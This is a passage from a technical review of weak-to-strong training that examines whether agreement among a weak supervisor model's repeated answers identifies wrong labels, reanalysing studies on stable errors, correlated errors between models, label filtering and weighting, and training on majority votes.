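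Measuring *L* requires true labels. Khanbayov and Kurban estimated it for three chart-reading models, using charts that a program drew in eight styles from known data. When the majority answer was wrong, the median *L* was between 1.33 and 1.50, which corresponds to thresholds between 0.75 and 0.67. Half of the wrong majority answers were more concentrated than the median, so some could exceed even those thresholds.

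### How often supervisors repeat an error

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted stable errors directly. When a model's greedy answer to a question was wrong, they drew 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. They classed the error as stable if all 16 answers had the same meaning under the two-way entailment test from semantic entropy, and as inconsistent otherwise. This definition is strict, because a model that gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time would repeat it 15 times in a row less than half the time.

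In tests of nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors on trivia and science questions, but the number of stable errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Stable errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors. For example, if a small model makes 100 stable and 300 inconsistent errors, and a large one makes 100 and 50, the stable share rises from 25% to 67%.

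Larger models may give less varied answers, which would make some inconsistent errors stable even if the models weren't misinformed about more questions. Either way, the trend suggests that agreement detects a larger share of a small supervisor's errors than of a large one's. The trend doesn't show whether this is also true of people, or of models finetuned to produce labels.

Tan and colleagues then tested how well different scores separate errors from correct answers. For each of four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, they made one set in which every error was stable and another in which every error was inconsistent.

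| Score | AUROC, stable errors | AUROC, inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Average token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Classifier trained on the model's activations | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

The low AUROC for semantic entropy follows largely from the definition of a stable error. Unanimous answers have zero entropy, so a correct answer can only tie with a stable error or rank below it. If every stable error scored zero, the AUROC would be half the share of correct answers that also scored zero, and could never exceed 0.5. (Two of the eight results are slightly above 0.5, so some stable errors must have had a higher score, perhaps because the researchers drew new samples to calculate it.)

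The other scores don't fail on stable errors by definition, so their results are more informative. They all did worse on these errors, but P(True) and the trained classifier still beat chance. A model's activations therefore carry some information about stable errors that its repeated answers don't. The number of stable errors matters more than the AUROC of semantic entropy because it shows how many errors agreement cannot detect.

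Some errors also persist when the order of the options changes. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, asked GPT-4o nine questions 1,200 times each, shuffling the three options every time and leaving out the passage that each question was about. On three of the questions, the model chose the same wrong option more than 99% of the time, even though it lacked the information it was meant to use.

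A few apparent stable errors are mistakes in the answer key. Bradley also examined the answers of 37 models to over 12,000 multiple-choice questions. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same option, which was wrong according to the key. In six of the seven, the key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. Such questions were very rare, but a search for confident errors will tend to find them.

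Reasoning before answering may also make wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched a reasoning mode on and off without changing the models' weights and collected 74,944 samples on five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two randomly drawn wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on. On questions with unlimited possible answers, the models gave 43 to 65% as many different answers with reasoning on as with it off. This harmed voting less than these figures suggest, because reasoning also left fewer questions on which varied answers could have changed the result.

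In longer texts, one error can make later errors more stable. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured semantic entropy on false claims by four small Qwen3 models. Entropy was 28 to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in the run. If a supervisor writes long labels, its later mistakes may therefore seem more reliable than its first.

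### Errors that pass an agreement filter

Recent large models also make many errors that an agreement filter keeps. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 200 questions from each of four financial datasets. Three contain multiple-choice questions from professional exams, and the fourth, FinQA, has questions that require calculations from financial tables.

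The researchers altered the questions in up to ten ways, including paraphrasing them, translating them, reordering the options and adding irrelevant text. For each kind of change, they compared the model's answer to the original question with its answers to three altered versions. (One kind, negating the question, changes the correct answer, so it isn't a prompt variant in the sense used here.) This gave 23,170 observations, each with a consistency score based on the entropy *H* of the four answers:

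$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln 4}.$$

They treated a score of at least 0.8 as high consistency.

| Consistency | Correct | Wrong | Error rate | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% | 60% |
| Low | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% | 40% |
| All | 21,156 | 2,014 | 8.7% | 100% |

In the study by Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, the high-consistency group held 90% of all observations and 60% of the errors. They emphasise the 60%, but the group would have held about 90% of the errors if consistency carried no information. Dropping the other 10% of observations removes 40% of the errors and lowers the error rate by a third. This filter is useful, but most of the errors remain because it drops so few observations.

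The researchers also argue that a stricter threshold wouldn't help. As they raised it from 0.5 to 1, the share of observations that were both wrong and above the threshold fell only from 7.2% to 5.05%, and the curve was nearly flat from 0.6 onwards. Having only four answers per observation explains much of this, since the score can take just five values:

| Split of the four answers | Score |
|---|---|
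| All the same | 1.00 |
| 3–1 | 0.59 |
| 2–2 | 0.50 |
| 2–1–1 | 0.25 |
| All different | 0.00 |

Every threshold from 0.6 to 1 selects exactly the unanimous multiple-choice observations, so the flat curve doesn't show that a stricter filter would fail if it used more answers. A model that gives a particular wrong answer 80% of the time, independently on each try, will repeat it in all four of four answers in 41% of cases, but almost never in all 50 of 50.

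The coarse score also affects the claim that 77.7% of the high-consistency errors, or 942, had "complete answer collapse", meaning that the model gave the same wrong answer every time. The three multiple-choice datasets contributed 248, 317 and 377 high-consistency errors, which also add up to 942. The 271 errors without collapse match the number from FinQA. It appears that every multiple-choice error in the group counted as collapsed and no FinQA error did. The multiple-choice errors had to count as collapsed because a high score requires four identical answers. The 100% rate for errors found by reordering options, relabelling them or rewording the wrong ones would then also follow from the scoring, so it doesn't show that these errors are more stable than others.

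All 23,170 observations come from about 800 questions, and the same question can appear under several kinds of change and in several test configurations. One persistent misconception can therefore count many times. The error rates describe the observations accurately, but the study's significance tests treat the observations as independent and so overstate how certain the results are.

### Why wrong answers agree

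The samples behind a wrong label may agree because the supervisor prefers one wrong answer to that question, or because something else makes the answers within one run alike. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tried to measure how much of the agreement the preference explains. They reanalysed the GPT-4.1 answers that students had collected for *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, in which each run contained 50 answers to one question. They considered only runs with a wrong majority answer and divided the average agreement by a reference value:

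$$\Gamma = \frac{\text{average agreement in runs with a wrong majority}}{(1-p)/(C-1)}.$$

Here *p* is the share of single answers that are correct and *C* is the number of possible answers. The denominator is the share each wrong answer would get if errors were spread evenly. For gpt-4.1 on GPQA, *p* was 0.474 and *C* was 4, so the denominator was 0.175. The index was 4.94, which means agreement on wrong labels averaged about 0.87.

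Zhang, Tang and colleagues then simulated runs of independent answers and calculated the same index for those with a wrong majority. In the simplest reference model, each question keeps its observed accuracy, but errors are spread evenly over the wrong answers. A second model gives each question a fixed preference among its wrong answers. To avoid using a run to predict itself, they estimated the preference and the accuracy from the other runs on that question. A third model lets the preference vary from run to run. The table shows how much of the observed index each reference model reproduced. The open-weight columns come from a new experiment with five Qwen and Gemma models.

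| Reference model | GPT-4.1 family, GPQA | GPT-4.1 family, AIME | Open-weight, GPQA | Open-weight, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors spread evenly | 43–55% | 34–44% | 45–64% | 43–67% |
| Fixed preference per question | 81–93% | 59–78% | 100–101% | 101–106% |
| Preference varies between runs | 85–101% | 138–210% | Not tested | Not tested |

For the open-weight models, a fixed preference accounts for all the agreement on wrong answers. This is expected, because samples from one model on one prompt are independent draws from the same distribution. The values slightly above 100% come from estimating each preference from only three other runs, and a simulation of that error reproduced them closely.

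The shortfall for the GPT-4.1 family is harder to explain. Qwen3.5-122B was right on 22% of its single answers to AIME questions, well within the GPT-4.1 family's range, and the fixed preference still reproduced all its agreement, so lower accuracy isn't the reason. The GPT-4.1 runs came from many students who wrote their own prompts, while the open-weight runs all used the same procedure. Zhang, Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore can't separate the effect of the model family from that of the procedure.

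The students' prompts are probably the simpler explanation. Suppose half of the prompts lead mostly to the wrong answer "12" and the other half mostly to "15". Agreement is high within each run, but the preference estimated from all the other runs is split between the two answers, so the simulated runs agree less. The third reference model, which allows for this variation, shows that differences between runs could be large enough to account for the shortfall, although it overshoots on AIME and so doesn't describe the data accurately.

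If so, repeated samples from a single prompt contain no hidden dependence that a better voting rule could remove. The decomposition doesn't show where the supervisor's preference comes from.

### Asking a second supervisor

A different supervisor can distinguish a right label from a wrong one if it doesn't make the same mistakes. This seems promising in one case that Tan and colleagues found, where Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's stable errors.

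They used this to improve the classifier that reads a model's activations. A second model reads the first model's answer, another classifier scores the second model's activations, and the method takes a weighted average of the two scores. For stable errors, this raised the AUROC by 0.01 to 0.08 when the training and test questions came from the same dataset, and by 0.05 to 0.10 when they came from different datasets. The classifiers need answers that someone has marked as right or wrong, but these can apparently come from another subject.

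Most of the benefit seems to require a stronger second model. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions, adding a 3-billion-parameter model raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.836 or 0.845, while adding a 70-billion-parameter model raised it to 0.879. With Qwen2.5-72B, the best weighting ignored the original model's activations. This benefit is of limited use in weak-to-strong training, where nobody has a trusted judge stronger than the supervisor.

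The financial study found much more overlap. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova compared GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,264 common items. Both models were wrong with high consistency on 159, and the researchers report that independent errors would have produced only 45. But 45 is the estimate for errors at any level of consistency, since it requires each model to be wrong on about 10% of the items. That matches their overall error rates and is about twice their rates of high-consistency errors. The 45 should therefore be compared with the 282 items on which both models were wrong at any level of consistency. If the common items resemble the rest, independence would predict only about a dozen shared high-consistency errors, compared with the 159 observed.

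Both comparisons show a strong association, but not necessarily a shared misconception. Suppose two models never miss the easy half of a test and independently miss 20% of the hard half. Each is wrong on 10% of the items, so multiplying their average error rates predicts that both will be wrong on 1%. The true figure is 2%, because some questions are harder than others.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, reduce this problem by counting how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. Across 349 models on another, with more options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

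Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models from different companies. Models with different names may not be independent. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

These findings are compatible because they use different denominators. Let *A* be the first supervisor and *B* the second. The share of *A*'s errors that *B* repeats is

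$$P(B \text{ wrong} \mid A \text{ wrong}) \times P(\text{same wrong answer} \mid \text{both wrong}).$$

Kim and colleagues measured the second factor. Tan and colleagues measured something closer to the product, but also required *B*'s error to be stable. If Llama-3.1-70B was wrong on 16% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made stable errors, and gave the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the product would be 9.6%. A low overlap can therefore mean that *B* is usually right where *A* is wrong, rather than that the two models make different errors.

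The financial figures are mainly relevant to the first factor. If each model was wrong on about 440 of the common items, the 282 shared items make up nearly two thirds of each model's errors. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had similar accuracy, so one was less likely to be right where the other failed. The type of question may also matter, because free-form trivia has many more possible wrong answers than a multiple-choice exam.

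A filter that uses a second supervisor works much better when the two supervisors share few errors. Suppose 20% of *A*'s high-agreement labels are wrong, *B* confirms 80% of the correct ones, and the filter keeps only labels that *B* confirms. If *B* repeats 10% of *A*'s errors, about 3% of the kept labels are wrong. If *B* repeats 60%, about 16% are wrong, which is only slightly better than the original 20% despite the lost coverage and extra computation.

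Experiments with voting show a similar range. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compared ways to choose among 12 candidate answers from Qwen3-235B. Consensus across several models chose better than Qwen's own votes on all seven benchmarks, by 0.5 to 20 percentage points. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a less successful case, in which a vote among 15 models was 84.3% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Voting may still be a reasonable choice when there are no true labels, since those labels are needed to find out which model is best.

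Shared errors also distort estimates of how many labels are wrong. Kim and colleagues scored models against the answers of judge models instead of the true answers. Every judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it marked the errors it shared with them as correct. The effect was especially strong for models from the judge's own company. Using a stronger model to check a weak supervisor's labels would therefore probably make the labels look more accurate than they are.

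## Filtering and weighting labels by agreement before training a stronger model

Dropping labels with low agreement may not produce a better student, even if the remaining labels are more accurate, because it also shrinks the training set and changes the questions and kinds of error it contains. To find out whether filtering helps, researchers have to train students on filtered and unfiltered labels and test both groups of students against true answers. Guo and Yang ran the most direct experiment of this kind.

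### Turning repeated answers into training data

Guo and Yang kept Burns and colleagues' set-up, changing only the labelling and the steps that depended on it. They made *N* versions of each question by reordering the options of multiple-choice questions and having GPT-4o paraphrase mathematics problems, then calculated the entropy of the supervisor's *N* answers.

In their example, the supervisor gives the answers 2%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 5%. The shares are 0.2 for 2%, 0.4 for 5% and 0.4 for 10%, so the entropy is

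$$-(0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.4 \ln 0.4 + 0.4 \ln 0.4) = 1.05 \text{ nats}.$$

Their first method filters the dataset, keeping only items whose entropy is no higher than the median, usually about half of them. If more than half have unanimous answers, the median is zero and the filter keeps all the unanimous items. The student then trains on every version of each kept item, paired with the supervisor's answer to that version. A kept item with a 4–1 split therefore still contributes one copy with the minority answer.

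The other method keeps all the items but changes how much each answer counts. Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly its output fits the label. Guo and Yang multiply the loss for an answer *a* by a weight that depends on its share $p(a)$:

$$w(a) = \frac{e^{p(a)/T}}{\sum_b e^{p(b)/T}}, \qquad T = 0.2.$$

The sum runs over the distinct answers to the item. In the example, 5% and 10% each get a weight of 0.42, and 2% gets 0.16. The constant *T* determines how much more weight common answers get than rare ones.

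Other ways of splitting five answers show that the weighting works as a gradual filter:

| Split of five answers | Entropy (nats) | Weight of the most common answer | Average weight of the five copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4–1 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 3–2 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| 2–2–1 | 1.05 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| All different | 1.61 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With weighting, an item with five different answers has a fifth of the influence of a unanimous one. Weighting also removes almost all the influence of the minority answer in a 4–1 split, which the filter leaves at full weight. A wrong answer that the supervisor repeats every time still gets the full weight of 1.

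### How the students performed

Guo and Yang used four datasets. HellaSwag involves choosing the most plausible ending to a passage, MMLU contains exam questions from 57 subjects, the part of ETHICS they used involves judging whether someone's behaviour is acceptable, and GSM8K contains the grade-school mathematics problems described earlier. Llama2-7B supervised three students (Llama2-13B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B), and Mistral-7B supervised Llama3-8B.

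The table averages their results over these four pairs. Because each item appears in several versions, the new methods produce more training examples than ordinary weak-to-strong training, so Guo and Yang also trained students on a sample the same size as the original dataset.

| Model | HellaSwag | MMLU | ETHICS | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 82.4% | 44.8% | 81.6% | 7.3% |
| Student, one weak label per item | 82.7% | 49.7% | 67.0% | 7.1% |
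| Student, filtered labels, same number of examples | 84.1% | 50.5% | 81.6% | 7.7% |
| Student, filtered labels, all versions | 86.2% | 50.9% | 81.3% | 7.8% |
| Student, weighted labels, same number of examples | 82.4% | 52.6% | 74.1% | 7.7% |
| Student, weighted labels, all versions | 85.6% | 52.3% | 80.6% | 8.4% |
| Student, true labels | 88.5% | 58.0% | 86.8% | 11.3% |

With all versions included, filtering raised accuracy in 14 of the 16 combinations of model pair and dataset, left it unchanged in one and lowered it in one. An improvement was expected because the low-entropy labels were more accurate.

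They also report the performance gap recovered:

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student on weak labels} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{student on true labels} - \text{supervisor}},$$

where each term is an accuracy on test questions. When Llama2-7B supervised Llama2-13B on MMLU, filtering raised the student's accuracy from 0.444 to 0.500. The supervisor scored 0.404 and the student trained on true labels 0.509, so the PGR rose from 0.39 to 0.91.

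The one loss was also on MMLU, where filtering lowered accuracy from 0.509 to 0.458 and the PGR from 0.55 to 0.28 with Mistral-7B as the student. But the student scored 0.509 when trained on a smaller sample of the same filtered data, so the loss probably didn't come from the items the filter dropped. The cause may have been training on more versions of the remaining items, or chance differences between training runs.

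PGR can be misleading when the gap is small. On ETHICS, the first pair had a gap of only 5 percentage points, and ordinary training left the student 12 points below its supervisor, which gives a PGR of −2.25. In two of the 16 combinations, Mistral-7B was more accurate than Llama3-8B trained on true labels, so there was no gap to recover.

The gain of about 14 points on ETHICS is by far the largest, but most of it only brought the students up to about the level of their supervisors, after ordinary training had left them far below it. Guo and Yang don't explain why ordinary training did so badly there. The GSM8K results are weak evidence for or against filtering, because the prompt told the models to give the number before explaining it, which prevented them from reasoning their way to an answer. The gap for the first pair was 1.6 points, or about 21 of the 1,319 test questions.

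### What the comparison leaves out

The filtered students trained on more reliable labels than the ordinary ones, but they also saw questions with the options in several orders. Seeing several orders could help by itself, because it makes a student less likely to learn the supervisor's preference for a position. Sampling down to the original number of examples doesn't remove this difference, since the sample still contains several orders. Guo and Yang's main tables include no student trained on all the versions without filtering or weighting, so they can't show how much of the gain comes from agreement.

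On HellaSwag, weighting did slightly worse on average than ordinary training with the same number of examples. It helped only when the student saw all the versions, so the gain may have come from the extra examples rather than the weighting. On ETHICS, filtering helped as much with the smaller sample as with the full set, and twice as much as weighting did with a sample of that size, so dropping items seems to have mattered there.

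The main tables also do not include a student trained on the majority answer to every item, which would show whether voting alone is enough. They do not compare agreement with the supervisor's confidence in a single answer, which can be measured without repeated queries. In the mathematics experiment, GPT-4o paraphrased the questions, and it is much stronger than any of the supervisors or students. Its paraphrases may have made the questions clearer, but no stronger model would be available to write them if the student were the most capable model.

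Uzunoğlu and colleagues used newer models to compare several ways of choosing training items. These included choosing at random, by the supervisor's confidence (the probability it assigned to its answer), and by a different form of agreement, whether two supervisors gave the same answer. They also tested their own method, a small network that takes the supervisor's activations as input. The table shows the students' average accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice questions. OLMo2-1B (43% accurate) supervised the OLMo2 students, and Qwen3-0.6B (53% accurate) supervised the Qwen3 students.

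| How the labels were chosen | OLMo2-7B | OLMo2-13B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 69.3% | 74.7% | 83.8% | 86.0% |
| Supervisor's confidence | 69.2% | 75.1% | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| Confidence, with five solved examples in the prompt | 72.0% | 77.9% | 84.8% | 86.5% |
| Agreement between two supervisors | 70.9% | 76.7% | 82.9% | 85.1% |
| Network that reads activations | 73.7% | 80.9% | 84.9% | 87.1% |
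| True labels | 73.8% | 81.2% | 85.2% | 87.0% |

Agreement between supervisors helped the OLMo2 students but left these two Qwen3 students slightly worse than random selection did. Confidence was almost useless with the plain prompt, but it beat agreement for all four students once the prompt included solved examples. Confidence is therefore a strong alternative to agreement and takes one query per item, though these results don't show how repeated answers from one supervisor would compare. The network did best, but it needs true labels for a similar dataset.

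### Repeated samples and larger students

All of Guo and Yang's models date from 2023 or 2024, and the students were hardly bigger than their supervisors. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran the closest later test in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, using somewhat newer models and a wider gap in size. Llama 3 8B supervised Llama 3 70B, and Deepseek 7B supervised Deepseek 67B. For each problem, the researchers sampled ten solutions with reasoning from the supervisor, using the same prompt each time instead of varying it, and kept the majority answer if agreement on it exceeded a threshold.

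They then tried to recover some of the dropped problems. They had the student trained on the filtered labels answer these problems, added its confident answers to the training set, and trained the original strong model again on the combined data. The table gives the PGR as a percentage. MATH is a set of competition problems harder than those in GSM8K.

| Student and dataset | Ordinary weak labels | Filtered labels | Filtered labels plus recovered problems |
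|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | 7% | 99% | 121% |
| Llama 3 70B, MATH | 36% | 113% | 121% |
| Deepseek 67B, GSM8K | 51% | 83% | 90% |
| Deepseek 67B, MATH | 66% | 120% | 127% |

These gains look very large partly because some of the gaps were small. For Llama 3 on GSM8K, closing 99% of the gap instead of 7% meant raising accuracy from 75.2% to 80.3%. The result for Deepseek on GSM8K is more impressive, since the gap was about 27 points and filtering raised accuracy from 62.4% to 71.1%.

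A PGR above 100% means that filtered weak labels produced a better student than true labels did. Each label in this experiment is a worked solution, so the two training sets may differ in how clearly they explain the steps as well as in how often the final answer is right. The filtered set also uses majority answers, whereas ordinary training uses the supervisor's direct answers, so voting may explain part of the improvement. The figures in the last column are the best across several thresholds, and someone with only weak labels couldn't tell which threshold was best.

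### Easier questions

Supervisors tend to give the same answer repeatedly on questions that are easy for them, so a strict filter leaves a training set of easier questions. Shi and colleagues measured this on MATH, whose problems have difficulty levels from 1 to 5. As they raised the agreement threshold, the average level fell from 3.48 to 2.66. The mix of subjects also changed, with counting and probability falling from 10.8% of the problems to 4.3%.

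Label accuracy kept rising with the threshold, but the student's accuracy rose at first and then fell. Shi and colleagues attribute the decline to losing hard and varied problems. The training set also got smaller, which could also lower the student's accuracy.

In an earlier experiment, Burns and colleagues isolated the effect of difficulty by training models on true labels, using only questions up to a certain difficulty and keeping the number of training examples the same at every cutoff. They defined a question's difficulty by the size of the smallest model that could reliably answer it. Test accuracy generally rose as they included harder questions, but for smaller models it began to fall again once the questions became too hard for them. Large models often did well even when trained only on easy questions.

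So losing the hard questions does some harm, but the harm may be modest for a capable student. Uzunoğlu and colleagues even list a bias towards easier items among the reasons their filter works. Whether a given threshold helps depends on how many errors it removes for each hard question it discards, and the experiments so far give no rule for predicting that without true labels.

### Fewer errors, but more systematic ones

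Filtering also changes the mix of errors. Suppose that 1,000 weak labels include 700 correct ones, 100 stable errors and 200 errors on items where the answers were scattered, and that a filter keeps 560 of the correct labels, all the stable errors and 20 of the other errors. The error rate falls from 30% to 18%, but stable errors rise from 10% to 15% of the training labels and from a third to five sixths of all errors.

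This matters because different kinds of label errors affect students differently. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues represented science questions by a list of features taken from a GPT-4-family model. Each supervisor could use only some of the features, while its student could use all of them and could therefore reproduce the supervisor's errors. The student was hardly more accurate than its supervisor. The researchers then flipped true labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the supervisor's. A student trained on these labels was far more accurate than the labels themselves.

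In a third version, they added random errors to one supervisor's labels. The student was nearly as accurate as the supervisor's original labels. It had averaged out the random errors but learned the systematic ones.

They repeated the comparison by finetuning language models on ordinary text datasets. Every set of labels had the same error rate as a real weak supervisor, but the errors fell on different items:

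- random items
- the longest prompts
- the shortest prompts
- items on which a strong model trained on true labels was least confident
- items that this strong model answered correctly with the most confidence

The resulting PGRs varied widely. When the errors fell on the longest prompts, students quickly learned to reproduce them. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training. With labels from a real weak supervisor, students often improved at first and then began to copy the supervisor's mistakes.

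The student's performance depends heavily on whether it can predict the supervisor's errors. In an extreme case, Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's answer to every prompt, so the student could match the weak labels just by repeating it. The average PGR dropped from around 0.2 to 0.002.

These results weaken the case for filtering by agreement. Filtering most reliably removes scattered errors, which are closest to random and which a student with enough data would partly average out anyway. The stable errors stay in the training set. A rise in label accuracy from 70% to 82%, as in the example above, may therefore help the student less than an equal rise from removing errors of every kind. Filtering probably helps more when data are scarce, because the student then has fewer examples to average over.

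A stable error isn't necessarily easy to learn, though. A student may copy one wrong date that its supervisor has memorised, but it can't apply that mistake to other questions. If the supervisor always prefers the longer option, the student can learn that rule and give worse answers across questions. Agreement is equally high in both cases. Guo and Yang did not compare the errors that passed their filter with those it removed, so their results don't show which kind was more common.

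Li and Cai make the distinction exact for a simple class of students, which can learn only certain functions of the input and always find the closest fit to the labels. They divide the supervisor's error into a part $e_\parallel$ that such a student can represent and a part $e_\perp$ that it can't. If *A* is the student's mean squared error after training on true labels, then

$$\text{supervisor's error} = \lVert e_\parallel \rVert^2 + \lVert e_\perp \rVert^2, \qquad \text{student's error} = A + \lVert e_\parallel \rVert^2.$$

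The student inherits only the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent, and it inherits that part in full. It beats its supervisor only if the part it can't represent is larger than *A*. In one of the paper's examples, two groups of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other.

In this theory, a filter's value depends on how much of the learnable error it removes. Agreement doesn't measure this, and it can't be determined from unlabelled data. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the same supervisor outputs are consistent with two sets of true answers. The student's squared error is 3 lower than its supervisor's on one set and 1 higher on the other. A limited number of true labels can resolve this uncertainty. The theory doesn't cover finetuning a whole language model. It also assumes that the student is trained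 on the same inputs whichever labels it gets, so it can't account for the loss of hard questions.

### Agreement among several labellers

*DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar filter to the individual steps of written arguments about whether switching off one gene in a cell changes the activity of another. The small model Qwen3-4B wrote the arguments. Chan and colleagues wanted to train a process reward model, which scores each step so that a user can pick the best of several arguments. Having experts label more than four million steps would have been too expensive.

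They got each step's label from a majority vote among two kinds of labeller. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, judged the step under three different prompts. Three smaller models each continued the argument from that step several times, and counted the step as correct if enough of the continuations reached the right answer. Their agreement score is one minus the variance of the labels:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \mathrm{Var}(\ell_1, \dots, \ell_M),$$

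where each $\ell_m$ is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one. If *s* is the share of labellers in the majority, the variance is $s(1-s)$. With six labellers, a unanimous step scores 1, a 5–1 split 0.86, a 4–2 split 0.78 and an even split 0.75. The score therefore ranks steps in the same order as ordinary agreement, but a threshold of 0.75 would exclude almost nothing.

Chan and colleagues also averaged this score over each step's 20 most similar steps, reasoning that a label is safer to trust if the labellers also agree about similar cases. They divided the steps into four groups by whether agreement was high or low on the step itself and on its neighbours. They then trained reward models on different groups and used each model to choose among eight arguments about a type of cell absent from the training data. The table gives the average F1 score.

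| Step labels used for training | F1 |
|---|---|
| High agreement on the step and its neighbours | 63.4 |
| High agreement on the step only | 60.6 |
| High agreement on the neighbours only | 57.5 |
| Low agreement on both | 52.4 |
| First group plus steps with low agreement on both | 64.2 |
| All steps | 64.0 |

The first four rows come closest to isolating the effect of agreement. When the neighbours were of the same kind, high agreement on the step itself added 6 to 8 points. However, the first group contains about 62% of all the labels, so part of its advantage may come from having more data.

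The last two rows show less benefit from filtering, which reduced the number of labels used but did not produce a better model. Adding the least reliable labels to the most reliable ones raised the score slightly, and training on everything did about as well as training on the best group. Chan and colleagues suggest that some low-agreement steps are hard rather than wrong, which fits the evidence on difficulty. On a second task, linking genetic variants to disease, the ranking changed with the method of finding neighbours. In one version, training only on steps with low agreement on both measures gave 85% accuracy, against 79% for steps with high agreement on both.

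The experiment also differs from weak-to-strong training because its weak labels for individual steps relied on true final answers, which a weak supervisor wouldn't have. The judge saw the true answer to each question, and the continuations were checked against it.

### Choosing labels by what the student knows

Agreement depends only on the supervisor's answers. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) instead train the student to estimate the probability that it can answer a question correctly. If the estimate is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer instead of the supervisor's. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, moved slightly towards the labels of similar questions. This can correct an error that the supervisor would repeat every time, provided that the student's own answer is right.

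When Qwen-1.8B supervised Qwen-14B, the PGR rose from 45% to 71% on science questions, from 18% to 41% on yes-or-no questions about a passage, and from 21% to 45% on questions that require commonsense reading. Without the student's estimates, the adjustment towards similar questions raised the PGR to 63% on the science questions and 31% on the yes-or-no questions, but did not raise it on the commonsense questions.

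The method needs true labels from another dataset to train the student's estimates of its own knowledge, and it depends on those estimates being accurate in the new setting. Lang and colleagues trained the estimates on school science questions. The estimates separated questions the student could answer from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.89 on another set of science questions, but 0.64 on a commonsense test and 0.48 on GSM8K, which is no better than chance. A student that misjudges its own knowledge would replace correct weak labels with its own mistakes.

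## Training a model on its own majority answers

Lang and colleagues replaced some weak labels with the student's own answers. A model can also do without a separate supervisor by answering each question many times and then training on its own majority answers. This training directly increases agreement, so it tests whether agreement is still a guide to correctness when a model is optimised for it.

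*Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022) describes an early version of this method. The method starts from questions without answers, samples several reasoned solutions to each and finds the majority answer. It then finetunes the model on every solution that reached that answer, each written in several formats. The original model generates all the solutions, so the labels stay fixed during training.

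### Test-time reinforcement learning

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, made voting part of the training itself. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts at a task and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the model practises on the test questions themselves, without seeing the answers:

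1. The model writes 64 solutions to a question.
2. The most common final answer becomes the label.
3. Of the 64 solutions, 32 go into training. Those that match the label get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0.
4. An update makes the rewarded solutions more likely.
5. The updated model votes again the next time the question comes up.

The table shows how often a single answer was correct before and after this training. AMC is a mathematics competition on which these models score higher than on AIME, and MATH-500 is a sample of 500 problems from the MATH dataset.

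| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 32.6% → 59.3% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

The gains were large in mathematics and small on GPQA's science questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved on benchmarks it had not been trained on, so the training did more than make its answers to the training questions more consistent.

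Zuo and colleagues also found that a single answer from the trained model could be more accurate than the original model's majority vote. If training only made the model repeat its original majority answer to each question, it could not be more accurate than that vote. Practice on one question apparently improves answers to others, and later votes then supply better labels. Some of the improvement may have other causes, though. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) cites studies in which models improved with spurious rewards or had already seen the test questions, and it says that when training without labels works is still unsettled.

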